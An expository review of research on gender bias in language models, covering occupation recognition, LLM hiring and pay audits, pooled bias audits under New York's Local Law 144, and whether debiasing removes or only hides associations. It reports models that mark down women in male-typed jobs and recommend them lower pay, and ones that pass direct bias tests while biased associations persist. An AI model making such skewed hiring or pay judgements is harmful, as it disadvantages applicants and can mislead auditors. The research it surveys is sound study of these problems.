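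In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) removed names and pronouns from 270 biographies per job, inserted each of 470 first names in turn, and asked four models for the person's occupation. Llama 3.1 8B recognised pastors more often when they had typically male names, and dietitians more often when they had typically female ones. It labelled a writer of religious books for sports fans a pastor when the name was Luis or Logan, but a journalist when it was Alejandra or Khadijah. Only the name had changed, so it must have caused the difference. The correlations between how female a name was and how often the model recognised the job (−0.55 for pastors and 0.68 for dietitians) measure how consistent the pattern was, not how many people it would affect.

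Recognition gaps might also grow if models train on model-written text. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on human biographies, had it write new endings for those biographies, and then trained it on the results. After five rounds, a combined score for its recognition gaps had risen from 13.2 to 19.4, while its accuracy at choosing between two jobs had fallen only from 80% to 77%. When the model instead wrote whole biographies based on a few examples, the score rose to 18.8 in the second round but fell back to 13.5 by the fifth.

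Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the model shows other signs of damage. This fits the first round with the human-written openings, when the gap score rose to 15.8 and the model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed. But by the fifth round, the test score had fallen from 42% to 32%. The experiment was also harsher than ordinary training, in which machine-written biographies would be mixed with many written by people.

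## How language models judge women applying for male-dominated jobs

An employer can screen applicants without training its own classifier by giving a general-purpose language model a job advert and some CVs, and asking it to score the applicants or pick the best one. Amazon's recruiting tool was trained on CVs sent to one company, but every employer that uses the same general-purpose model gets the same associations.

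Researchers have tested dozens of models this way, and their results seem to conflict. The models favoured men in some studies, women in others, and neither on average in a large study from November 2026.

### What lack of fit predicts

If models judge applicants the way the lack of fit theory says people do, the result of a paired test should depend on the job. The gap for each job is:

gap(job) = women's selection rate − men's selection rate

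The theory predicts a negative gap in male-typed jobs, growing as the job becomes more male-typed, and studies of human evaluators have also found bias against men in female-typed ones. These invented figures show what that could do to an average:

| Job | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 30% | 27% | −3 |
| Nursing | 30% | 33% | +3 |
| Average | 30% | 30% | 0 |

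If an audit reported only the average, readers would conclude that the model ignores gender, although gender affects an applicant's chances in both jobs. The average also depends on which jobs the researchers include. With three jobs like construction for every one like nursing, the average would be −1.5 points. Galos and Coppock made the same objection to averages in audits of human employers.

A model could produce this pattern without representing what a job requires, since it may have learned only that *he* often appears near *welder*. A single suitability score also cannot distinguish doubt that a woman can do the job from a penalty for being forceful, which breaks a norm for women. Results that match the lack-of-fit prediction therefore do not show that models reach their judgements the way people do.

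### A choice between Mr. X and Ms. X

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, tested six small open models on 332,044 real job adverts from an Indian government portal. For each advert, they told the model that two candidates, Mr. X and Ms. X, were equally qualified, and asked which one should get an interview. They provided no CVs, and used titles rather than first names because a first name can also hint at social class.

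The measure of the overall preference was:

female callback rate = times Ms. X was chosen / times either candidate was chosen

Most of the models favoured men. The rate at which they chose women was 1.4% for Ministral, 41.0% for Llama 3.1 and 87.3% for Gemma 2. Llama 3.1 declined to choose in 6% of cases, and the others in 1.5% or fewer.

Llama 3.1's overall female callback rate changed greatly with the personality that Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi prompted it to adopt. The rate fell to 11% when the personality was low in agreeableness and rose above 95% when it was very open to experience. About 2% of the adverts stated a gender preference, and the models mostly followed it, although many jurisdictions prohibit such preferences.

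The choices also followed stereotypes about jobs. Men were more likely to get the interview in construction and extraction, and women in personal care and service. For Llama 3.1, the individual words in an advert explained nearly half of the variation in how likely the model was to choose the woman. The model was more likely to choose her when the advert mentioned empathy, motivating people or basic typing, and less likely when it mentioned aggression, supervision or advanced coding. It also leaned towards women for flexible jobs and towards men for jobs with night shifts or frequent travel.

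These word associations resemble communion and agency, so they match the lack-of-fit account more closely than a simple link between gender and job titles would. But adverts for male-dominated jobs probably also contain more agentic words, and the analysis does not fully separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the job being male-dominated.

### Measuring segregation

The models chose women at very different overall rates, so Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi equalised these rates before comparing how the models distributed women and men across jobs. A model assigns a probability to choosing Ms. X and normally chooses her if that probability is above 50%. The researchers adjusted this threshold for each model until it chose her for half of the adverts.

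They then calculated the dissimilarity index, a standard measure of segregation:

D = ½ × Σ_j |W_j / W − M_j / M|

W_j is the number of adverts in occupation j for which the model chose the woman, and W is the number across all occupations. M_j and M are the same counts for the man. An index of 0 means that both are spread across occupations in the same way, and 1 means that they have no occupation in common. Here is an invented example with 100 recommendations for each gender:

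| Occupation | Woman chosen | Man chosen | Difference in shares (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Office work | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Nursing | 50 | 20 | 30 |

The index is ½ × (0.30 + 0 + 0.30) = 0.30. Moving 30 of the women from nursing to construction would make the two distributions identical.

The index ranged from 21% (Granite and Qwen) to 38% (Gemma 2) across the six models. When a model chooses women and men equally often overall, the index also equals the average gap between their shares of the recommendations in each occupation, weighted by the number of adverts. An occupation's recommendations therefore split, on average, roughly 60 to 40 in the least segregated models and 69 to 31 in the most segregated one. Choosing by coin toss would also give an index above zero, but only about 4% with 400 adverts per occupation.

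After this adjustment, most models still recommended women for jobs that paid less. Advertised pay was lower by between about 9% (9 log points) for Llama 3.1 and 57% (84 log points) for Ministral. Llama 3 instead recommended women for jobs that paid about 16% more. Only 36% of the adverts gave a salary range. These figures compare different jobs, so they do not show that a model would offer a woman less for the same job.

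Equalising the rates makes the models comparable but does not show what an employer would get. An employer who used Ministral without adjusting the threshold would interview almost no women in any occupation, which would matter more than which occupations the few selected women were chosen for.

This experiment is good evidence that the models associate particular jobs with a gender, but much weaker evidence of how they would judge real applicants, because the two candidates had no qualifications, experience or achievements to compare. People's bias from perceived lack of fit is also strongest when they know little about the individual.

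### When a model writes the CV and scores it

*Automating inequality?*, which researchers at Bocconi University published in *PNAS* in November 2026, tested newer models on complete CVs. The six models were Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek 3.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, according to Antipov (2026) in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab. The models wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations in the US labour market, or 60 per model for each occupation. The researchers varied the applicant's gender, kept the other conditions the same, and then had models score the CVs and recommend salaries.

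The models introduced stereotypes when they wrote the CVs, before anyone judged the applicants. Women's CVs put more emphasis on friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties that rarely lead to promotion. When the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier could still tell with 81% accuracy whether a model had written a CV for a woman or a man. Leininger and colleagues found a similar result for German CVs. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) notes that the 81% figure applies to the experimental CVs and does not measure how well an employer could guess a real applicant's gender.

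In the judging stage, the direction of the bias depended on the occupation:

| Outcome | Difference for women |
|---|---|
| Score, occupations with at most 10% women | About 2.7% lower |
| Score, occupations with more than 80% women | About 2.7% higher |
| Score, all occupations | Close to zero |
| Chance of passing the first screening, occupations with under 10% women | 4.8 percentage points lower |
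| Recommended salary, gender stated | 1.6% lower |

This pattern matches what lack of fit predicts for male-typed jobs and the bias against men that researchers have found in female-typed ones. It also resembles the pattern among human employers, although the recent evidence that they penalise women in male-typed jobs is weaker. If the gap changes linearly between the two groups of occupations, it would be zero near an even split of women and men. In the audits of human employers that Galos and Coppock reanalysed, the gap was zero at about 37% women.

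In the experiment that Elass (2024) preregistered as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, language models write CVs for applicants described as women, applicants described as men, and applicants whose gender is not stated. With the third group as a baseline, researchers can tell whether a gap between women and men arises because the models treat one group better or the other worse.

### Wording and labels

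The two stages can add up to a larger disadvantage than either causes alone. Let S(t, l) be the average score of a CV that a model wrote for gender t and that carries the label l. The total gap between women and men then splits into two parts:

S(woman, woman) − S(man, man) = [S(woman, woman) − S(woman, man)] + [S(woman, man) − S(man, man)]

The first bracket changes only the label, so it measures how the model responds to the applicant's stated gender. The second measures the effect of the wording, since the text changes while the label stays the same.

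Antipov reports that the models scored the same document differently when its stated gender changed, and that the wording they had chosen for women and men also affected the scores. As an invented example, suppose that a CV written for a man scores 80, and that one written for a woman scores 79 when labelled as a man's and 77.8 when labelled as a woman's. The label accounts for 1.2 points of the 2.2-point gap, and the wording accounts for the other 1 point.

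Most paired tests change the gender on a CV and keep the rest the same, so they measure only the effect of the gender label. If an AI writes CVs that describe women as helpful and men as ambitious, these tests would miss any harm that wording does to women.

Giving the models detailed information about an applicant's education and experience made the CVs for women and men more alike, but the bias in scoring remained. Asking the models to be gender-neutral also changed little. Asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the study. Women's scores rose in every kind of occupation, including those where women already had an advantage.

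### From a small score gap to a lost interview

The difference in scores is only 2.7%, and Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI who comments on the study in SMC España, considers the effects small. Even a small difference can change who gets an interview, because employers usually interview only applicants above some cut-off, and many applicants score close to it.

Suppose men's scores average 75 and women's average 73, which is 2.7% lower. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 and the employer interviews everyone who scores above 80, about 37% of the men and 32% of the women get interviews. This gap of 5 percentage points is similar to the one in the Bocconi simulation.

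The gap also depends on how selective the employer is. With a cut-off of 95, about 9% of the men and 7% of the women would pass. The difference shrinks to 2 points, but women are 22% less likely than men to get an interview, compared with 13% at the lower cut-off. A percentage-point gap from one simulation therefore does not apply directly to an employer with a different cut-off.

Carrasco Farré is concerned that the same small difference could affect thousands or even millions of applications. A single biased manager affects one team, and managers' biases may partly cancel out across companies. But many employers could use the same model, so a woman it marks down at one company is more likely to be marked down at the next.

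### Audits in which women come out ahead

Other audits have found that models prefer women, and there are too many of them to dismiss as outliers. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 leading models a job description and two CVs suited to the profession, one with a female first name and the other with a male first name, and asked them to choose the better candidate. Rozado showed each pair twice, swapping the names the second time, so a model that relied only on the CVs would choose the same one both times and select equal numbers of women and men.

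Across 70 professions, the 22 models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women. A model that picks the same CV before and after the genders are swapped has chosen one woman and one man, so only pairs in which it picks the same gender twice can move the result away from 50%. A rate of 56.9% means the share of pairs in which the woman won twice was 13.8 percentage points higher than the share in which the man did. The preference for women did not determine every choice, since the CV or its position could still have decided many of the other pairs.

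Another audit tested ten models and found that seven were significantly biased against men in at least one industry. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more willing to hire women but recommended lower pay for them.

In *Auditing large language models*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues changed application materials to imply that candidates belonged to different groups, and found that the models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. They hypothesise that this comes from post-training meant to correct bias. As Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi note, the applications were for teaching jobs in schools. Women do most of these jobs in the United States, so lack of fit would not predict a penalty for women, and the result is weaker evidence against it than a similar result for male-dominated jobs would be.

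In a test on CVs with names, universities and employers common in Mexico, the model favoured women for chief financial officer, a high-status role that would normally count as male-typed. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, though it is only one role.

Some audits have instead found a strong preference for men. Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* describes one in which models generally preferred CVs with male-sounding names but never favoured names associated with Black men. Averages for all women and all men can hide differences by race as well as by occupation.

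### Overall preference and differences between jobs

Much of the disagreement makes more sense if two things are kept apart: whether a model favours women or men overall, and how its preference changes from one job to another. A simple equation includes both:

gap(job) = a + b × (women's share of the job − 50%)

Here a is the gap in a job with equal numbers of women and men, and b is how much the gap changes as women's share rises. Three invented models show how the same b can go with very different averages:

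| Model | Gap in construction | Gap in office work | Gap in nursing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Second | +2 | +5 | +8 | +5 |
| Third | −8 | −5 | −2 | −5 |

On average, one model is neutral, a second favours women and a third favours men. But in all three, women do 6 points worse relative to men in construction than in nursing. Women applying for construction jobs would be at a disadvantage with the first and third models but at an advantage with the second, even though its preferences vary by job in the same stereotyped way.

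The six models that Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi tested ranged from almost never choosing women to nearly always choosing them, but all six segregated women and men by occupation once the overall rates were equal. The Bocconi study found almost no overall preference, but it still found differences between jobs. Post-training may produce the same pattern in stories, where it makes women more common overall but leaves carpenters mostly male.

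Rozado found an overall preference for women that held across many professions. This contradicts the claim that models penalise women in general, and it counts against the claim that they penalise women in most jobs stereotyped as male. The preference could still be weaker in engineering than in nursing. To test this, researchers would have to compare the size of the preference in each profession with women's share of that profession.

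Carrasco Farré argues that earlier studies contradicted each other because the effects are opposite in different jobs. That probably explains part of the disagreement, but it cannot explain all of it. If every model had the average gap of zero that the Bocconi study found, a test across a broad mix of 70 professions should not have found a preference for women in all 22 models.

### How the design changes the answer

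The form of the question could explain some of the remaining difference. When a model must choose between two equal candidates, a very slight preference can decide every case. If it would score a woman 80.1 and an identical man 80.0, separate scores would show almost no bias, but a forced choice could go to the woman every time. Rozado found a difference of this kind, with women scoring only negligibly higher when the models rated each CV on its own. It is therefore risky to compare a 56.9% selection rate with a 2.7% difference in scores. Real shortlisting falls somewhere between separate scoring and forced choice, since a recruiter may score applicants separately but still has to choose among those with similar scores.

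Most of the models Rozado tested also tended to choose whichever candidate came first in the prompt. Swapping the names stops this from creating a false gender gap in a study, but when an employer compares two applicants only once, their order may affect the result.

The way a study signals gender can change the direction of its result. When the Bocconi study replaced the explicit statement of gender with a first name, five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 did the opposite. The models Rozado tested favoured women more strongly when the CV had an explicit gender field as well as a name. A stated gender may trigger whatever a model learned in post-training about treating women fairly, while a name may be too weak a cue. But that would not explain GPT 5.4's reversal, and names also carry information about race, age and class.

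The amount of information about the applicants could matter too. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave the models no CVs, and most of their models favoured men. Rozado supplied full CVs, and all the models favoured women. This fits the idea that stereotypes matter more when there is little information. But the studies also used different models and jobs from different countries. In the Bocconi study, more detail did not remove the scoring bias.

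The age of the models doesn't explain the pattern on its own either. Gemma 2 and Ministral both came out in 2024 and had nearly opposite preferences. Rozado's models were mostly newer and favoured women, but the even newer models in the Bocconi study had almost no average preference. Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) described an earlier version of the Bocconi study in a December seminar abstract, also called *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. They reported that the models discriminated against women, especially in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations. In the published version, the average gap in screening was close to zero, but the gaps by occupation remained. The change could come from newer models, a different analysis or both.

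A more decisive experiment would test the same models on the same CVs and jobs, changing one of these features at a time. It would also report the gap for each occupation, because a change in wording might shift the overall preference without changing the differences between jobs.

### Pay

The evidence is more consistent on pay than on selection. The Bocconi models recommended 1.6% less for women on average, even though their average screening gap was close to zero. That is about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000, and the difference could reach about $186 in occupations where men earn much more than women. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* found that models favored women in hiring but gave them lower pay. The models that Born and colleagues tested also recommended lower salaries to women who asked for advice.

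One possible reason is that text about pay includes many statistics and stories in which women earn less, so a model that predicts what a typical woman earns would give a lower figure. Developers may also have trained models more thoroughly to avoid preferring one gender in hiring decisions than to avoid small differences in recommended salaries. These experiments don't directly support either explanation, and the pattern is not universal, since GPT 5.4 reverses it.

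The gap in recommended pay is far smaller than the actual gender pay gap, as Carrasco Farré points out, but the two measure different things. The actual gap partly reflects differences in occupation, hours and experience, while the experiment compares applicants with similar records. Fair recommendations would therefore have no gap, however large the gap in the labour market.

Selection and pay also need separate tests because an advantage in one can hide a disadvantage in the other. An employer that checked only who received offers might find that its system slightly favoured women and miss that it suggested lower salaries for them.

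### What simulated applications leave out

None of these experiments followed a real person through a hiring process. In the Bocconi study, models invented the applicants, and the tests were in English and used the US labour market as their reference. Bot Mutiny notes that the researchers did not measure recruitment outcomes or lost wages. Real applicants correct their CVs, and recruiters can ignore a score or interview someone the system ranked low. Recruiters could also make the bias worse, for example by trusting a low score more when it matches their own doubts about a woman.

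Employers may also use products that behave differently from the underlying model, because a product can add its own instructions, extract only certain facts from a CV or combine the model's score with other tests. In July 2026, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reported that two recruitment platforms gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Generic AI-written CVs also scored higher than human-written ones, even though they lacked obvious information.

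Inconsistent scores make bias harder to detect. If a woman's CV gets 74 and an identical one from a man gets 78, the difference could be due to gender or to variation between runs. A researcher has to repeat the test many times to tell which. The inconsistency is also unfair to individual applicants, even when it affects women and men equally.

The studies also don't show whether a model would treat women better or worse than the recruiter it replaces. A model that lowers a woman's chances by 4.8 points in a male-dominated job could be better than a manager who lowers them by 10, but worse than one who does not discriminate. To find out, researchers would have to give the same applications to the model and to the employer's own recruiters, then track who gets hired.

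### What an average-rate audit would miss

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. The central measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the audit uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but the rules do not require separate results for each occupation.

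An audit that pools occupations can therefore miss the pattern in the Bocconi study. In the earlier example, women's selection rates were 27% in construction and 33% in nursing, and men's were 30% in both. If every group had the same number of applicants, the pooled rate would be 30% for both women and men, and the impact ratio would be 1.

More realistic applicant numbers could make the result even more misleading. If each job had 1,000 applicants, with women making up 10% in construction and 90% in nursing, the tool would select 324 of the 1,000 women (27 in construction and 297 in nursing) and 300 of the 1,000 men. The audit would show a slight disadvantage for men, with an impact ratio of 0.93, and would not reveal that women in construction were worse off.

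A similar problem has occurred with a real hiring tool, though with race rather than gender. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) describes a Stanford-led study of assessments on the hiring platform pymetrics. Earlier audits had found no significant racial disparities because they combined outcomes across positions instead of examining each position separately. The new analysis found that about 29,000 more applications from Asian job seekers would have advanced if the tool had selected them at the same rate as the most-selected group for each position.

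Separate results for each occupation would help but would not automatically reveal a problem. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, though auditors often use 0.8, a rule of thumb from US federal guidelines. In the construction example, the impact ratio for women is 27/30, or 0.9, which would pass. A gap of 4.8 points would put the ratio below 0.8 only if the tool selected fewer than 24% of men. If it selected half of them, the ratio would be about 0.90.

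Small numbers of applicants also make audits difficult. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 27% and 30% at the usual significance level, an audit would need about 3,500 women and 3,500 men in the same occupation. Few employers receive that many applications from women for construction jobs. Vendors could combine records from several employers for the same occupation, but differences in how those employers use the tool could affect the result.

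Selection rates from real applicants also reflect both bias and differences in qualifications. If the women who apply for a male-dominated job are more qualified than the men on average, equal selection rates could hide discrimination against them. A paired test avoids this problem, and an auditor can create as many pairs as needed. An auditor who ran a paired test for each occupation and also examined real applicants' selection rates would detect differences that an overall average or a small sample of hiring records cannot show.

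## Whether stereotypes can be removed or only hidden

A remedy for gender stereotypes can remove an association from a system or only keep it from showing up in the test used to detect it. An association that remains can still affect other tasks. The difference is easiest to see in word vectors, where researchers can inspect everything the remedy changed.

### Subtracting gender from a word vector

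Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted neutral words such as *nurse* to be equally close to *he* and *she*, while *father* stayed close to *man*. They had already found a direction for gender, so they removed each neutral word's projection onto it:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

Here w is the word's vector, g is the gender direction scaled to length 1, and w · g measures how far the word lies along that direction. They did not apply this step to words that are gendered by definition, such as *mother* and *queen*.

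In an invented example, each word has two numbers. The first is gender, so g is (1, 0), *woman* is (1, 0) and *man* is (−1, 0). The second is positive for words that appear in text about caring for people and negative for words that appear in text about machines.

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *nurse* | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| *receptionist* | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| *engineer* | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) |
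| *mechanic* | (−0.8, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |

After the subtraction, all four words are equally close to *woman* and *man*, so a test that measures only the gender direction would find no bias. But *nurse* is still next to *receptionist* and opposite *engineer*, so a program could sort the words into the same two groups using the second number alone.

The subtraction does weaken some links between gender-neutral words. In the Google News vectors, *receptionist*, *waitress* and *registered nurse* were among the five occupations most closely associated with *softball* rather than *football*. After the subtraction, all three dropped out of the top five, and their replacements included *infielder* and *major leaguer*.

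### Recovering the groups

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested how much of the grouping survives in real vectors. They took the 500 words that had leaned furthest towards women and the 500 furthest towards men, and had a program divide them into two clusters without gender labels. They then trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and had it guess the original lean of 4,000 others. They also checked whether occupations that had leaned towards men still had more male-leaning words among their nearest neighbours.

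They ran the same tests on GN-GloVe, a method that tries to prevent the problem during training. It pushes as much gender information as possible into the last number of each vector, and users can then delete that number.

| Test | Original word2vec | After subtraction | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
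| Correlation between an occupation's original lean and its neighbours | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Random guessing would score about 50% on the first two tests, so both remedies left most of the grouping in place. Male first names were also still significantly associated with career words, and female first names with family words.

Some of what the program recovered may be subject matter rather than gender. The words that leaned towards men included *teammates*, *training camp* and *knee surgery*, and those towards women included *breastfeeding* and *diets*. A program can separate sports reports from health articles without using gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues meant to keep links between words on the same subject, because vectors that no longer connected one football word with another would be of little use.

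But the warning about applications applies whatever causes the grouping. In Gonen and Goldberg's example, a CV classifier never sees an applicant's gender but still learns to prefer men, because it learns from words associated with other male-leaning words. The CV studies by Parasurama and Sedoc found many such words.

### Passing a direct test

Similarly, if post-training teaches a language model not to endorse a stereotype, the association may be gone, or it may remain and influence answers to less obvious questions.

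Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, compared direct and indirect tests of bias. On the direct tests, when a question did not contain enough information to single out a member of one group, GPT-4 correctly gave that as its answer 98% of the time. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

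The indirect test adapts the psychologists' Implicit Association Test. The prompt lists words in random order and tells the model to write one of two labels, such as *girl* or *boy*, after each. For science and the humanities, the score is:

score = (humanities words labelled *girl* / all words labelled *girl*) + (science words labelled *boy* / all words labelled *boy*) − 1

A score of 1 means every label fits the stereotype, 0 means no pattern, and −1 means every label reverses it. In one answer, GPT-4 labelled five sciences, including *physics* and *engineering*, as *boy*, and five humanities, including *literature* and *music*, as *girl*. It reversed the stereotype for the remaining four words, including *chemistry* and *philosophy*. The score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

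Across eight models from 2023 and 2024, Bai and colleagues found stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. Larger models tended to have stronger associations.

The test has no neutral option, so a model that has learned the stereotype but would never apply it to a person could still pair the words this way, because the prompt offers no other basis for pairing them. Bai and colleagues therefore also asked models to make a decision about people. Each model wrote profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. Seven of the eight models tended to give Ben the management workshop.

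In GPT-4, each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.7. This link is limited evidence because GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, and its decisions closely matched the word pairs. After writing "management–Ben", a model may make a decision that is consistent with that pair. The profiles could also matter, since giving Ben a job in management would make the model more likely to choose him.

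Models also showed more bias when comparing two people than when judging one. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 about a single female student, it approved of her studying science 91% of the time and the humanities 100%. In hiring, Rozado likewise found more bias when models had to choose between candidates than when they scored each one separately.

Some evidence also counts against the idea that post-training hides associations. *Investigating how LLMs propagate female stereotypes* (2026) compared stereotypes inside three older models with those in their output. The two correlated most strongly, at 0.55, in the version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. If instruction training mainly kept learned stereotypes out of the output, the correlation should have been weaker in that version.

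### Association tests with reasoning switched on

Many newer models write out intermediate steps, called reasoning text, before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave the association test to four model families with and without reasoning text. The averages below cover 15 stereotypes about gender, race, religion and health.

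| Model family | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The pairing of careers and families, which is the closest to lack of fit, had the second-largest drop of the 15. The GPT comparison is the least controlled, because GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models. For Claude, Apsel and Jones only switched reasoning on or off, and the old associations return when a user turns it off, so reasoning seems more likely to be hiding the associations than removing them.

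A second experiment supports this reading. It used words that are neutral in meaning but usually appear alongside positive or negative ones, such as *restore* (peace, health) and *cause* (damage, illness). Reasoning did not weaken these associations as it had the social ones. The models that improved had probably learned to recognise a socially sensitive task and answer it differently, while their other associations from text stayed the same.

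The improvement is also far from universal. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, tested ten models in a medical setting and found that step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce bias. The effect may depend on how a model reasons. Llama has no built-in reasoning, so Apsel and Jones told it to work step by step, and its score did not change.

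### Longer reasoning on pairings that break the stereotype

The length of a model's reasoning text may be another sign of a hidden association. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) measured it in five models. The prompt gave a rule, such as always sorting men under *career* and women under *family*, followed by a name such as *Steve*. The other condition reversed the rule. The right answer is obvious in both conditions, so Lee and Lai compared how many reasoning tokens a model used to reach it.

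Three of the ten tests were about gender. In all three, four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B) used significantly more reasoning when the rule broke the stereotype. Averaged over the ten tests, o3-mini used 53% more. DeepSeek-R1 had smaller differences.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite. When the rule matched the stereotype, it used about 67 more tokens for careers and families, about 67 more for mathematics and the arts, and 48 more for science and the arts.

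In *When AI Hesitates* (2026), Lai explains that the measure is based on a comparison with people, who respond faster when an answer comes to mind easily. A reasoning model that writes more is spending more effort, but prejudice is only one of several possible causes.

### Bias, caution or unfamiliarity

Two of the ten tests did not involve people. All five models, including Claude, used more reasoning when the rule paired insects with pleasant words and flowers with unpleasant ones, or weapons with pleasant words and musical instruments with unpleasant ones. Text seldom describes insects as pleasant, so the rule conflicts with what the models learned, and the extra reasoning is not a sign of prejudice. A rule that puts men under *family* could take more reasoning for the same reason.

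Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The First Impression Problem* that a model forms a preliminary guess as soon as it reads a question, and tends to reason at excessive length when its later steps contradict that guess. This could happen when the guess for *Steve* is *career* but the rule requires *family*. On this account, the extra text reflects a learned association between men and careers, but that association need not affect how the model would treat a real applicant.

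Caution better explains Claude's results. Claude refused 21% of the requests, and 84% of its refusals came when the rule matched the stereotype, perhaps because it treated those requests as more objectionable. Its reasoning also discussed bias far more than the reasoning of the other models whose text Lee and Lai could read. They left refusals out of the main comparison, but the same caution could have lengthened the answers Claude did give.

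Some details don't fit this explanation well, however. The abbreviation *IAT*, for the psychologists' test, appeared 1,231 times in Claude's reasoning when the rule went against the stereotype and only 441 times when it matched. If recognising the test made the reasoning longer, Claude should have written more in the first case, but it wrote less. Lee and Lai attribute the reversal to safety mechanisms in their abstract but treat the cause as an open question in the body of the paper. Nearly all the refusals came in the tests about race, so they also reveal little about gender.

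Researchers dispute what a slow response means even in people. Dolan (2026), in *New study challenges the core assumption*, reports an analysis of 109,000 test sessions suggesting that conscious effort to avoid mistakes affects scores more than automatic prejudice does. Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) object more broadly, in the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, that reasoning text does not reliably show how a model works.

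Unfamiliarity seems the most plausible explanation for the gender-test results of the four models that agree, and it is also the least alarming. A stricter test would add pairings that are as rare in text as men paired with families but carry no social meaning. If the gender pairings still took longer than these, something other than rarity would have to be responsible.

### A steering vector for expertise

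Researchers can also look for an association in a model's internal activity and then change that activity to see whether the output follows. Fuentes and Mueller did this for expertise. They wrote sentences that an expert might use, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and others for a novice, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They recorded the activity in one of the model's middle layers as it processed each sentence, which is a long list of numbers, and subtracted the average for novices from the average for experts:

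e = mean activity for expert sentences − mean activity for novice sentences

The result is a steering vector. Projecting the model's activity onto it, as one projects a word onto the gender direction, gives a score for how much the model treats a person as an expert. Adding a multiple of the vector to the activity should make the model behave as if the person were more expert, and subtracting it should do the reverse.

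In a hiring test, three small models read 111 CVs for an IT job and answered yes or no to each. Each CV appeared under four names, which suggested a Black or White woman or man. These are the shares of candidates that the models would hire:

| Model | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

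The expertise vector clearly affects hiring decisions, but it may measure more than expertise. In Llama, rejected candidates had slightly higher expertise scores than accepted ones. Vectors for collaboration and adaptability also changed Llama's decisions, and the vectors for most of these qualities overlapped heavily.

The evidence about gender is much weaker. Without steering, the models accepted women and men at similar rates: 47.7% and 49.1% for Gemma 2 2B, 77.5% and 79.3% for Gemma 2 9B, and 95.5% and 95.0% for Llama. Neither these differences nor those in expertise scores were significant. In Gemma 2 2B, women's expertise scores were about 0.13 lower than men's, which is over half the gap between rejected and accepted candidates. In Gemma 2 9B, women's scores were slightly higher.

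Fuentes and Mueller also had users ask work-related questions and add "I'm a woman" or "I'm a man". Again they found no significant gender difference in expertise scores overall. They make a stronger claim, that gender affects a model's internal estimate even when its answers look unbiased. This claim rests on differences in particular occupations, and the direction and size of those differences varied with both the occupation and the model. Testing 20 occupations on three models gives 60 comparisons, about three of which would reach the usual significance level by chance. A real effect in some jobs could cancel out in an average, as it does in hiring scores, but a pattern that changes from model to model should be repeated on new questions before anyone relies on it.

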